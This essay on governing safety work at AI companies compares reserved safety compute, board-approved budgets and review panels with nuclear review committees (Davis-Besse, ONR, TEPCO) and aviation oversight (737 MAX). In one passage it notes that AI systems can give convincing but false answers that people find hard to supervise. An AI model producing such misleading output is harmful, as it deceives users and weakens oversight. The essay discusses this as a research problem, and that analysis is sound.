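The revised system put technical authority closer to the engineers who understood each project, but it also relied more on centre directors, who want their centres to win projects and complete them. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme overseeing NASA's new Moon rocket and crew capsule had given some officials both technical authority and programme duties involving cost and schedule. It compared this with the conditions before the Columbia accident. These changes weakened the technical authority without abolishing it or cutting its budget.

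NASA's experience doesn't prove that separate funding prevented accidents. The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in its last 22. At the earlier rate, it had about a two-in-three chance of completing those 22 flights safely even without reform.

NASA created its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, after the Columbia accident, and it is the part of NASA's response closest to reserved compute. The centre has its own budget and can run tests and analyses on any programme's problem. An AI company's board could similarly allocate a block of chips to the safety function, so that the head of research does not control that capacity. Under the Columbia recommendations, whoever controlled the chips could not also be responsible for shipping the model on time.

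### A third of the research budget

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known pioneers of modern AI, and 23 other researchers proposed a much larger share than OpenAI had. Their 2023 paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

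They argued that companies can't solve the main safety problems simply by training bigger models, though this often improves capabilities. People find it hard to supervise systems that produce convincing but false answers, and tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. These problems need dedicated research, but the estimates they cited put safety at only 1% to 3% of AI publications. They also noted that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

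Because the one-third share is based on a company's current budget, the amount would rise as the company spent more. The share also covers a wide range of work, from understanding how models reach their answers to reducing bias and defending society against misuse. A company could therefore reach a third and still spend little on testing its own models for catastrophic risks. The paper describes a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, but it includes no calculation to show that a third would be enough or that a quarter would be too little.

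Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers one way to think about size. In his model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, which makes models more powerful, 45% serving customers and 5% in safety research. He assumes that half of the company's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from studying models already in use, and that the rest has diminishing returns. If *s* is safety's share of compute, the pace of learning relative to the starting point is

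½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%).

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it to a third, almost seven times the starting share, speeds it up by about 80%. These returns are assumptions, so they aren't evidence for or against the number Bengio and colleagues chose, but they illustrate why a company could multiply its safety compute several times and be disappointed by the results.

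Timing mattered a good deal in the model. Gan started with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Giving safety a constant share of about 15% of compute, with the extra taken from customers, reduced the chance to 58%. Using more of that compute early, at the same loss to customers, reduced it to 51%, because knowledge gained early lowers the risk at every later stage. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the reasoning counts against any pledge that lets a company postpone most of its safety work to the final year.

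Extra compute for safety must also be taken from some other use. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for the benefits. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers, and he concludes that a company in this position should take the extra safety compute from capability research.

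### What companies disclosed in 2026

No large developer appears to have made a new numerical commitment of compute to safety since OpenAI's. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research. In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed that the US government require minimum shares of compute to go to customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect.

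Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company called the estimate conservative because it classified work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally. Soni also puts safety's share of the research carried out by AI itself at 12%, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as the share of all research compute that AI-driven research used.

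The 6% is a share of research compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, must be lower. The figure also covers only one week, from 13 to 20 July, and Gan notes that it depends on best-effort labelling. The share might be quite different in a week when the company was testing a major model. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor such figures, which would supply the verification that OpenAI's pledge lacked. But Anthropic has not promised to keep the share at 6% or any other level.

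A month later, Anthropic committed to putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value grows by half. The commitment does not cover safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this research stays inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. Anthropic's safety researchers therefore still compete for compute with everyone else at the company.

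Where companies publish no budgets, outsiders have counted research papers. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (2026) found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had clearly fallen. It adds that the share may have fallen only because the company's product teams began to publish more.

### Relabelling, waste and inputs mistaken for results

A company that must devote a fixed share of its compute to safety has an incentive to label more of its work as safety. Such labels are hard to police because some research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to cause harm and also easier to sell. If 6% of a company's research compute goes to pure safety work and another 10% to mixed work, it could report 6%, 11% or 16%, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the mixed work.

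Anthropic's rule of counting evenly mixed work as capability is a sensible default because it removes most of the benefit of relabelling. It could also discourage useful research, because a team would get no credit for making a product safer. A company could avoid that by reporting mixed work as a third category and having someone outside the research group check a sample of the labels.

Protected budgets can also lead to waste. A team that loses whatever it doesn't use may run pointless experiments in December to keep its allocation for January, and chips may stand idle while other researchers wait. The company can reduce both kinds of waste by lending out unused safety capacity, provided the safety team can reclaim it within hours. Reclaiming it has to be automatic, because if the head of safety must ask the borrower's manager for the chips, her team is again waiting for compute like any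 other.

The most serious objection to protecting compute is that compute is only an input. A safety team could use 20% of a company's chips on research that never affects a release, or run a huge number of tests, all of them too easy. Gan would measure the rate at which particular safety work reduces the assessed danger, but nobody can yet do so with any confidence. In the meantime, simpler records would help directors see how many planned tests the team finished before each launch, how long its jobs waited compared with the product group's, and how many times managers refused its requests for capacity. At OpenAI, a list of refused requests would have revealed the shortage months before Leike resigned.

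### A fixed share or a budget the board approves

A fixed share of budget or compute is easy to check and doesn't depend on how well the head of safety argues. It is also set in advance, like a bank's risk limit. Its weakness is that the right share may change when a new kind of model appears or when a new test needs far fewer resources than the one it replaces.

Gan's model suggests that this rigidity may do little harm. He compared share rules chosen in advance with the best share in each of several possible worlds, some where safety research was productive and others where it was not. At his main budget, committing in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points when safety work did not also advance capability. When it did, the increase was usually between 4.5 and 6 points. A company that fixes a share therefore has to define safety work carefully, or its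 safety budget will advance capability and speed up the danger.

Alternatively, the board can approve the safety budget every year, as it does the internal audit budget. Directors can respond to new evidence and fund projects that a formula would not have covered. But they will hear the chief executive's case for product spending in the same meeting, and few of them can judge whether a safety team needs 5,000 chips or 10,000. An annual decision is also slow for a company that reallocates its compute every quarter.

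A guaranteed minimum and board discretion work better together than separately. The company could reserve a minimum share of its current research compute for safety work, measured every quarter, and let the board add to it. Only the board could go below the minimum, and it would have to record its reasons. Internal auditors could compare the usage logs with the share the company reported. Part of the minimum should be set aside for urgent retests, so that a head of safety who needs to run 400 attempts in a week can do so without first asking the executive whose launch depends on the result.

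## Nuclear safety review boards and the duty to answer them

A head of safety with a secure job and plenty of computing chips can still lose the argument about a launch. Nuclear operators have standing committees that hear such arguments, and the committees' rules cover what happens when managers reject their advice. Managers nearly always keep the final decision, but the rules differ on who must be told when managers overrule the committee.

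### Two layers of review at American plants

American nuclear plants commonly have an on-site review committee and an off-site safety review board. The on-site committee consists mainly of the heads of departments such as operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry and radiation protection. It reviews new procedures and tests that affect nuclear safety, changes to safety equipment, proposed amendments to the operating licence, and events that the plant must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

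The committee gives its advice in writing to the plant manager, who decides. Under the NRC's older standard rules, the manager's decision stood even if the committee disagreed, but the committee had 24 hours to notify a senior executive and the off-site board in writing.

The off-site board includes senior engineers and managers from elsewhere in the company. Most boards also have outside experts, such as retired executives from other operators or former regulators. A 1976 industry standard endorsed by the NRC required at least five members and let only a minority come from the organisation that ran the plant. The board meets at least twice a year. It reads the on-site committee's minutes, reviews violations and significant events, and checks the safety evaluations behind changes to the plant. It reports to a senior executive and can recommend a shutdown but can't order one.

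Each body partly makes up for the other's weakness. The on-site members know the plant well, but they work for the manager they advise and often review their colleagues' projects. The off-site members have less to fear from the manager, but they visit only occasionally and depend heavily on the papers they receive.

In 1995, the NRC allowed operators to move the detailed rules for both bodies from their licences to their quality assurance programmes. Operators still need the NRC's approval to weaken a commitment in those programmes.

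### Independence from cost and schedule

Quality assurance staff use checks, audits and inspections to find out whether others have done safety-related work correctly. Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires that they have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (quoted in slides by the NRC, 2009). The wording had not changed by late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations.

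The rule allows quality staff to consider budget and timetable, as long as neither can override a safety concern. Operators can choose any organisational structure that achieves this.

That flexibility makes the rule hard to enforce in quiet periods, because an inspector can read the organisation chart but can't see how the quality manager will behave when a finding could delay a restart. An AI company could use the same wording for its safety function and add a few conditions that outsiders can check. For example, the head of safety should not have a bonus that depends on launch dates or a performance review written by the executive responsible for a launch.

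### Britain's nuclear safety committees

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. Condition 13 requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee and consult it on specified matters. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*, last updated in March 2026, includes the text of the condition and guidance for inspectors on judging an operator's compliance.

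A committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting, and deputies don't count towards the five. Members are not independent if they benefit from the operator in any way other than their committee fees, so employees, directors, contractors and consultants don't qualify as independent. A retired employee may sit on the committee but can't be its only independent member. The operator sends ONR each new member's qualifications and experience, and must remove anyone ONR objects to.

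The operator needs ONR's approval to set up the committee and to change its terms of reference, so managers can't narrow its role on their own after a difficult meeting. ONR expects the committee to see safety cases, the plant changes that matter most for safety, and the operator's arrangements for complying with its licence. It also expects the committee to consider staffing strategies, outsourcing and reorganisations, so the committee can object to cuts in a safety department before they affect any particular job.

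The committee only advises. ONR doesn't want operators to ask the committee to approve or endorse anything, because this could undermine its advisory role. The operator remains responsible for safety and can't defend a bad decision by saying the committee approved it.

An operator that intends to reject all or part of the committee's advice must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR also expects the operator to record those reasons in the minutes of the meeting where it rejected the advice and to share them with the committee's chair, who tells the members. ONR receives a full record of every committee meeting within 14 days, so it can compare the operator's account with what the committee discussed.

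The duty to notify applies only to advice that, if ignored, could seriously harm nuclear safety or breach the licence. Managers can reject the committee's other points without telling ONR. This spares the regulator trivial disputes, but it also gives managers a reason to persuade the committee to record an objection as a "point for consideration". The full minutes offer some protection if someone at ONR reads them closely.

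Operators can also get urgent advice outside a normal meeting if ONR has approved the procedure. ONR allows this only for genuine safety problems and specifically rules out using it for commercial convenience.

### Advice that management must answer

Condition 13 creates something between ordinary advice and a veto, which could be called "answerable advice". Managers may overrule the committee, but they must explain why to someone they don't employ.

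| | Advice | Answerable advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | management | management | management, but only if the reviewers agree |
| What management must do to proceed against an objection | nothing | give an outsider its reasons | persuade the reviewers to withdraw it |
| Cost when the reviewers are wrong | little | time spent on an explanation | an unnecessary delay |
| Most likely failure | management ignores the reviewers | the outsider accepts a poor explanation | management appoints compliant reviewers |

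Suppose reviewers object to ten launches and are right about three. A veto delays all ten, seven of them unnecessarily. If the reviewers can only advise, a chief executive who dislikes delays may launch all ten on schedule. If he must explain each override, he will probably give way where he can't write a convincing explanation. This works well if mistaken objections are easier to answer than correct ones, as they often are, because a company can repeat a test and show that a bad result was a fluke. The duty to explain achieves nothing if he can write an equally persuasive explanation for all ten.

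The duty to answer may also change how managers think before anyone writes a letter. A manager who knows that an outsider will read his reasons has to work out what they are, and he may find that he has few reasons besides the launch date. His answer is also a document that investigators will read if something goes wrong. The risk is that he asks lawyers to draft something safe and uninformative.

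ONR warns that compliance with condition 13 doesn't necessarily show that a committee is effective. There seems to be no public study of how often British operators reject their committees' advice, or of whether the duty to notify ONR has changed their decisions. The case for requiring operators to answer their committees' advice therefore depends mostly on reasoning about incentives, and an American accident shows how that reasoning can fail.

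### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Ohio, then run by FirstEnergy. The cooling water in its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The equipment that moves the control rods passes through 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, in the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. Water leaked through cracks in one nozzle, and the acid slowly dissolved the steel around that nozzle.

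In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle found a cavity about the size of a pineapple where the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was there to resist corrosion, not to contain pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and depended on its emergency systems.

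The staff had seen many signs of trouble. Inspections during refuelling in 1996, 1998 and 2000 found boric acid on the head, and by 2000 some of it was rust-coloured. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted weeks, but by late 2001 they were clogging within a day or two. Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head so they could inspect and clean it properly, but managers repeatedly postponed the work.

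The staff assumed that the deposits came from acid dripping from joints above the head, because those joints often leaked at reactors of this design. They also believed that dry acid on a hot head would do little damage. They dealt with the other signs one at a time, by changing the filters and cleaning the air coolers. After the 2000 inspection, the plant's quality assurance auditors praised the cleaning of the head, although some of the deposits were still on it.

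Davis-Besse had both layers of review, a Station Review Board and a Company Nuclear Review Board. Neither appears to have recognised the threat to the reactor vessel head or pressed for a shutdown. To do so, they would have had to doubt the plant engineers' explanation and ask to see the metal under the deposits. Giving the boards a veto would have made no difference, because they had raised no objection for managers to override.

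The NRC then also asked for an explanation. In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but accepted a compromise date of 16 February after the company argued that its earlier inspections gave enough assurance. In its letters, the company did not make clear how much the deposits had blocked the inspectors' view of the nozzles.

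FirstEnergy had to explain to the NRC, a powerful outside regulator, why it wanted to keep operating, and the NRC accepted an inaccurate answer. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the NRC's decision, but the agency's chairman disputed this finding.

An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It said FirstEnergy, the industry and the NRC had all failed to act on experience from other reactors, and that FirstEnergy had given too little attention to safety problems at the plant. The company's own investigation found that managers had focused on production and done the minimum the rules required. The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal investigation and acknowledged that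 prosecutors could prove employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

These penalties probably make other operators more careful about what they tell the NRC, but they came years later and depended on workers finding the cavity before the lining burst. A duty to answer advice works only if the outsider can check the facts before accepting the explanation. At Davis-Besse, a video of the reactor head from the 2000 inspection would have been more useful than another letter.

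### TEPCO's oversight office after Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. In a 2013 reform plan, the company admitted that it could have prepared better for the tsunami. That May it set up a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office, which reported to TEPCO's board and not to its nuclear division. Its first head was John Crofts, a former safety director at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. His staff observed work at the plants, advised managers and reported their findings to the directors, and TEPCO published summaries.

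TEPCO also published the number of recommendations the office had made and the number managers had completed. These counts show that the office was active and that managers responded, but not that it changed any important decisions. TEPCO wrote most of this evidence itself, and no independent study of the office's effect seems to exist.

Later events at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, give reason for doubt. In 2017 the company acknowledged that it had known since 2014 that a building it planned to use as an emergency centre might not withstand a strong earthquake. It had not properly informed the regulator. In 2020 an employee entered the control room using a colleague's identity card, and the company left faulty intrusion detectors without adequate replacements. In April 2021 Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant, which kept it from restarting. The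 regulator lifted the order in December 2023.

The security failures are an imperfect test of an office concerned with nuclear safety. ONR likewise excludes matters that concern only security from its committees' formal remit, because the site licence gives it no power over them. The emergency building is more relevant because it concerned both safety and candour towards the regulator. The office may still have prevented other problems that nobody heard about. The record does show that TEPCO's managers could keep important information from outsiders for years while an oversight office reported to the board.

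### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Among AI companies, OpenAI has the closest equivalent to a nuclear review committee. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of leaders from different functions. Before a deployment that the framework covers, the group receives a report on what the model can do. It decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are strong enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. It can also consult outside experts, but the framework doesn't require this.

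The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The framework also lets leaders decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster" a launch by refusing to finish its review.

| | British nuclear safety committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | at least seven, including one from outside | company leaders, with no minimum number and no required outsider |
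| Appointment | the operator appoints, and ONR can object | the chief executive or a designate appoints, for one year at a time |
| Changes to its role | need ONR's approval | OpenAI decides, after the group makes a recommendation |
| Record of its advice | goes to ONR within 14 days | stays at OpenAI, though employees may request a summary |
| Rejection of its advice | the operator sends its reasons to ONR and the chair | no stated duty to give reasons to the group or an outsider |

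One-year terms let the chief executive replace a difficult member without dismissing them. The framework also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice for reviewers who might otherwise demand too much, but it also makes them partly responsible for protecting the schedule. An American quality manager could reasonably ask whether this is compatible with independence from cost and schedule.

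Someone reading OpenAI's records may be able to tell that leaders overrode the group, even if no record says so. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but does not promise to record why leaders rejected them. It does promise to publish its reasons for deploying major models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by the group's recommendations. Someone with access to both the group's documented decisions and this justification could compare them. But a justification can be informed by a recommendation without mentioning that it contradicts it.

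The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases, review decisions and demand reports. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't require leaders to tell the committee when they reject the group's advice. A short amendment could require them to do so before launch.

The group's formal position may be getting weaker. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the newer framework does not make the group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards. Breaches of that framework can lead to penalties in California, so the group has its strongest role only in the document with less legal force. The 2025 text made the group's review an ordinary part of every covered deployment, but in November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described risk determinations that "may be reviewed with"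 the group.

The 2025 version still appears to be in force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising it, but the company does not seem to have published a revision by late November.

### The launch case under three kinds of review

Suppose a review panel hears the arguments for and against launching a model, and agrees with the head of safety that the company should wait a month because the model helped a tester plan an attack on industrial control software.

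If the panel only advises, the chief executive can launch on schedule despite its objections. That may be the right decision, but he doesn't have to say which part of the panel's argument he rejects, and the directors may never learn that the panel met.

If the chief executive must answer the panel, he tells an outsider at once that he intends to reject its advice, and writes that the engineers consider the result a fluke. The outsider asks how many times they have repeated the test. With enough chips, the safety team can run 400 attempts in about a week, so there is time to find out. If the attack almost never works again, he can launch on time with better evidence. If it works often, he must either delay or state in writing that he is launching a model that can reliably help plan such attacks, which few chief executives would want to do.

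With a veto, the panel can stop the launch, and the chief executive can't override it with a clever explanation. But the panel's members then bear the blame for lost contracts, so they may become reluctant to object unless they are nearly certain. If the chief executive appoints them, he will look for more accommodating people next time. He may also argue that the next release is only a minor update, which the panel has no right to review.

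Advice that management must answer suits most disputes of this kind, because the evidence is uncertain and the objectors may be wrong. A veto makes more sense for a limit that the directors set in advance, because the panel then only has to decide whether the model has exceeded it. An AI company has no equivalent of ONR, so it would also have to choose an outsider to receive the chief executive's letter. An independent director could do this, but would need a technical adviser who could see the test logs. Otherwise the letter might be as hard to check as FirstEnergy's were.

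### Reviewing a model without a fixed design basis

Nuclear reviewers can check a proposed change against the plant's design basis, an advantage that an AI panel lacks. Every plant's design basis sets out in writing what its equipment must do and which accidents it must withstand, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. Engineers analyse those accidents before the plant opens. When someone proposes to replace a pump, the reviewers can ask whether the plant would still perform as assumed in the analysis. If it might not, the operator generally needs the NRC's permission to make the change.

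Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the metal that contained the reactor's pressure. This clear standard didn't help the reviewers find the leak. But if they had known where the acid was coming from, the plant would have had to shut down, and they wouldn't have had to debate how much corrosion was tolerable.

A frontier model's abilities emerge during training, without anyone having specified them all beforehand, and testers then try to discover them. OpenAI's framework treats the results of any one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The company may also make a model more dangerous after the review by connecting it to new tools.

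The standard can be unfinished when a company needs it. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified safeguards for that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI described the safeguards it was using, including isolated test environments and tighter access to the model's weights. But Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising these safeguards instead of having written them into the framework beforehand. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Reviewers in that position have to judge the safeguards and the standard for them at the same time, with an expensive training run on hold.

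A safety case can supply part of what is missing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as an argument that covers one particular way of deploying a system. That restriction matters because an argument about a chatbot may not hold once the same model can operate a computer. If the company writes the case before testing and lists the results that would defeat it, managers will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

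OpenAI's newer framework already requires its written justification to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company could give that list to its review panel before the first test. If the list included a tester obtaining a usable plan to attack industrial control software, the panel could spend its meeting on whether the plan would work rather than on whether such a plan should delay the launch.

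## Safety offices and delegated inspectors in aviation

Reviewers of AI models lack the detailed written standards that aviation has for its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can't check every aircraft against those standards itself, so it relies heavily on employees of airlines and manufacturers. Airlines must have a safety office, which looks for hazards and advises executives on how to deal with them. Some manufacturers also have delegated employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design or a finished aircraft complies with the rules.

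| | Airline safety office | Delegated employees at a manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | find hazards and check that corrections work | decide whether a design or aircraft meets FAA rules |
| Answer to | the airline's executives | the FAA for their findings, and the company for everything else |
| Power over a launch or flight | advice | can withhold a finding that the company needs |
| Pay and promotion | the airline decides | the manufacturer decides |

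### The director of safety and the accountable executive

The federal regulation *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, published online in the eCFR, requires an airline to have a full-time director of safety, as well as heads of operations and maintenance, chief pilots and a chief inspector. The airline's manual must state the director's duties and authority. If the director leaves, the airline has 10 days to tell the FAA. Officials use résumés and references to confirm that candidates have the minimum experience, according to the FAA's *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*.

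None of this stops an airline from dismissing a director who gives unwelcome advice. The rule doesn't limit the grounds for dismissal or require the FAA's consent, and it doesn't guarantee the director a budget or private sessions with the board. The chief risk officer of a large bank has considerably more formal protection.

The aviation rules instead make one person, the accountable executive, responsible for the whole airline's safety. The eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* requires this person, usually the chief executive, to have final authority over operations and control the money and staff those operations need. FAA guidance (2026) adds that the accountable executive provides adequate resources for safety management. An executive who underfunds the safety office therefore can't later claim that someone else controlled its budget.

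Meta's Chief AI Officer has a similar role to an airline executive, in that both can overrule a safety head who reports to them. But the airline executive also has to satisfy a regulator that can demand the company's safety records and ground its aircraft.

### From a hazard report to a correction

A safety management system (SMS) is a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, reducing the risks they create and checking that the reductions last. A 2015 FAA rule made an SMS compulsory for airlines. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter and air-tour operators and to companies that manufacture aircraft whose design approvals they hold. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to implement their systems.

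Suppose an airport changes its arrival route, and several pilots report that they now begin their final approach too high and too fast. The airline's safety staff study the route, the aircraft, the crews' procedures and air traffic control's instructions. They estimate how likely an accident is and how severe it would be, and compare the result with the level of risk the airline has defined as acceptable. The airline must also have specified which managers may accept a risk, so a junior manager can't accept this one without that authority.

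The staff then propose a correction, such as starting the descent earlier. Before pilots adopt it, the airline must assess whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. If air traffic controllers could fix the problem, the airline must notify them too.

After a correction, the safety staff monitor flight data and new reports. If high approaches fall from 12 per 1,000 landings to three, the correction is probably working, but if they fall only to 11, the staff must return to the risk assessment and look for a better one. AI companies often do the first half of this cycle before a launch, but they also need to monitor their safeguards afterwards.

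The cycle depends on people reporting problems, including their own mistakes. A pilot who briefly descended too low may be the only person who knows why. The rule in the eCFR therefore requires a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. It also limits that protection by requiring a policy that defines unacceptable behaviour.

An airline's promise not to punish pilots who report mistakes doesn't fully protect them, because the FAA can still suspend their licences. Many airlines therefore have an Aviation Safety Action Program, an agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union. Representatives of each review the reports together and generally respond to honest mistakes with correction or training instead of punishment. NASA has run a separate reporting system since 1976, and it removes names before sharing lessons from the reports. Pilots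 have less reason to distrust NASA because it can't discipline them.

### Whether safety offices made flying safer

American passenger airlines have an excellent safety record. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people near Buffalo in February 2009, none had an accident that killed more than one person until January 2025, when a regional jet collided with an Army helicopter near Washington and 67 people died.

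The dates only weakly support the idea that safety offices caused the improvement in airline safety. The requirement for a director of safety dates from December 1995, and several airlines had major fatal crashes in the following years. The 2015 rule gave airlines until 2018 to adopt a safety management system, by which time the long period without a major accident had lasted nine years. Some airlines had voluntarily adopted one earlier, so those systems may have contributed.

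Airlines also improved in other ways. Cockpit systems now warn pilots about nearby terrain and aircraft, engines fail less often, and simulators let crews practise emergencies. Because every large airline must have a safety office, researchers cannot compare similar airlines with and without one. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a substantial improvement would be hard to detect.

The FAA argued in its 2024 rule that a safety management system (SMS) can improve safety by helping a company plan and control its work. But a 2012 research review by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found few good studies and no agreement on which parts of an SMS mattered most. It is easier to show that a particular report led to a particular correction. An AI company that copied the system could expect to find and fix more problems, but the airlines' record wouldn't prove that this would prevent a catastrophe.

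### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA delegates work to companies through a legal arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). An authorised company forms a unit of employees, known as unit members, who perform specified tasks for the regulator. Boeing received this authorisation in 2009. By 2024, its unit had more than 1,000 people, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a report that Congress required.

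When Boeing changes a design, its ordinary engineers produce calculations and test results to show that the aircraft still meets a particular rule. A unit member examines this evidence and, if they judge it sufficient, makes a finding of compliance, which has the same effect as one by an FAA engineer. The FAA keeps some findings for its own staff and audits the unit's work. Other unit members inspect parts and finished aircraft, and can issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual aircraft are safe to operate.

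A unit member is legally distinct from Boeing while making a finding and must act independently of it. Boeing must give the member enough authority and prevent other duties from interfering. But the same person may spend the rest of the week as a Boeing engineer who reports to a Boeing manager and hopes to be promoted.

Before 2009, the FAA also relied on Boeing engineers, but it appointed them individually, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under ODA, Boeing chose the unit members, who reported to Boeing managers.

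The main argument for delegation is that the manufacturer has the expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), a travel blog's defence of the practice, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and the number of Boeing engineers at 40,000 or more. The blog gives no source for these numbers, but nobody disputes that the gap is large. Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire many more specialists or approve aircraft much more slowly.

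### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

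The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface up to about 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

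A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people (ch-aviation's *US FAA allows Boeing to certify B737 MAX, B787 aircraft* (2026)).

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. That rating made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several delegated employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

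A report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, summarised in Insurance Journal (2021), found that FAA officials had not received details of the design changes. The FAA also lacked the expertise and staff to oversee the Boeing employees who approved parts of the aircraft on the agency's behalf.

The House committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegated employees, who had a legal duty to act independently. Even so, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

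The survey doesn't establish that pressure kept anyone quiet about MCAS. Some of those who knew about the 10-second test may have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots, or thought the result was someone else's responsibility. If so, better protection would not have helped much. They needed a rule requiring them to report any test result that contradicted a safety assumption to the FAA, whatever they thought of it.

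### The ban on interference

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects as unit members. It also may not delegate certain decisions about safety-critical design features until it has verified the assumptions about how people will respond (letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). This directly addresses the MCAS error, because the FAA must examine an assumption like the four-second response before it delegates the work.

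The act also makes it illegal for supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with unit members. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) defines interference as either blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the unit member improperly, or giving the member duties that conflict with the delegated work. A supervisor who interferes faces a civil penalty.

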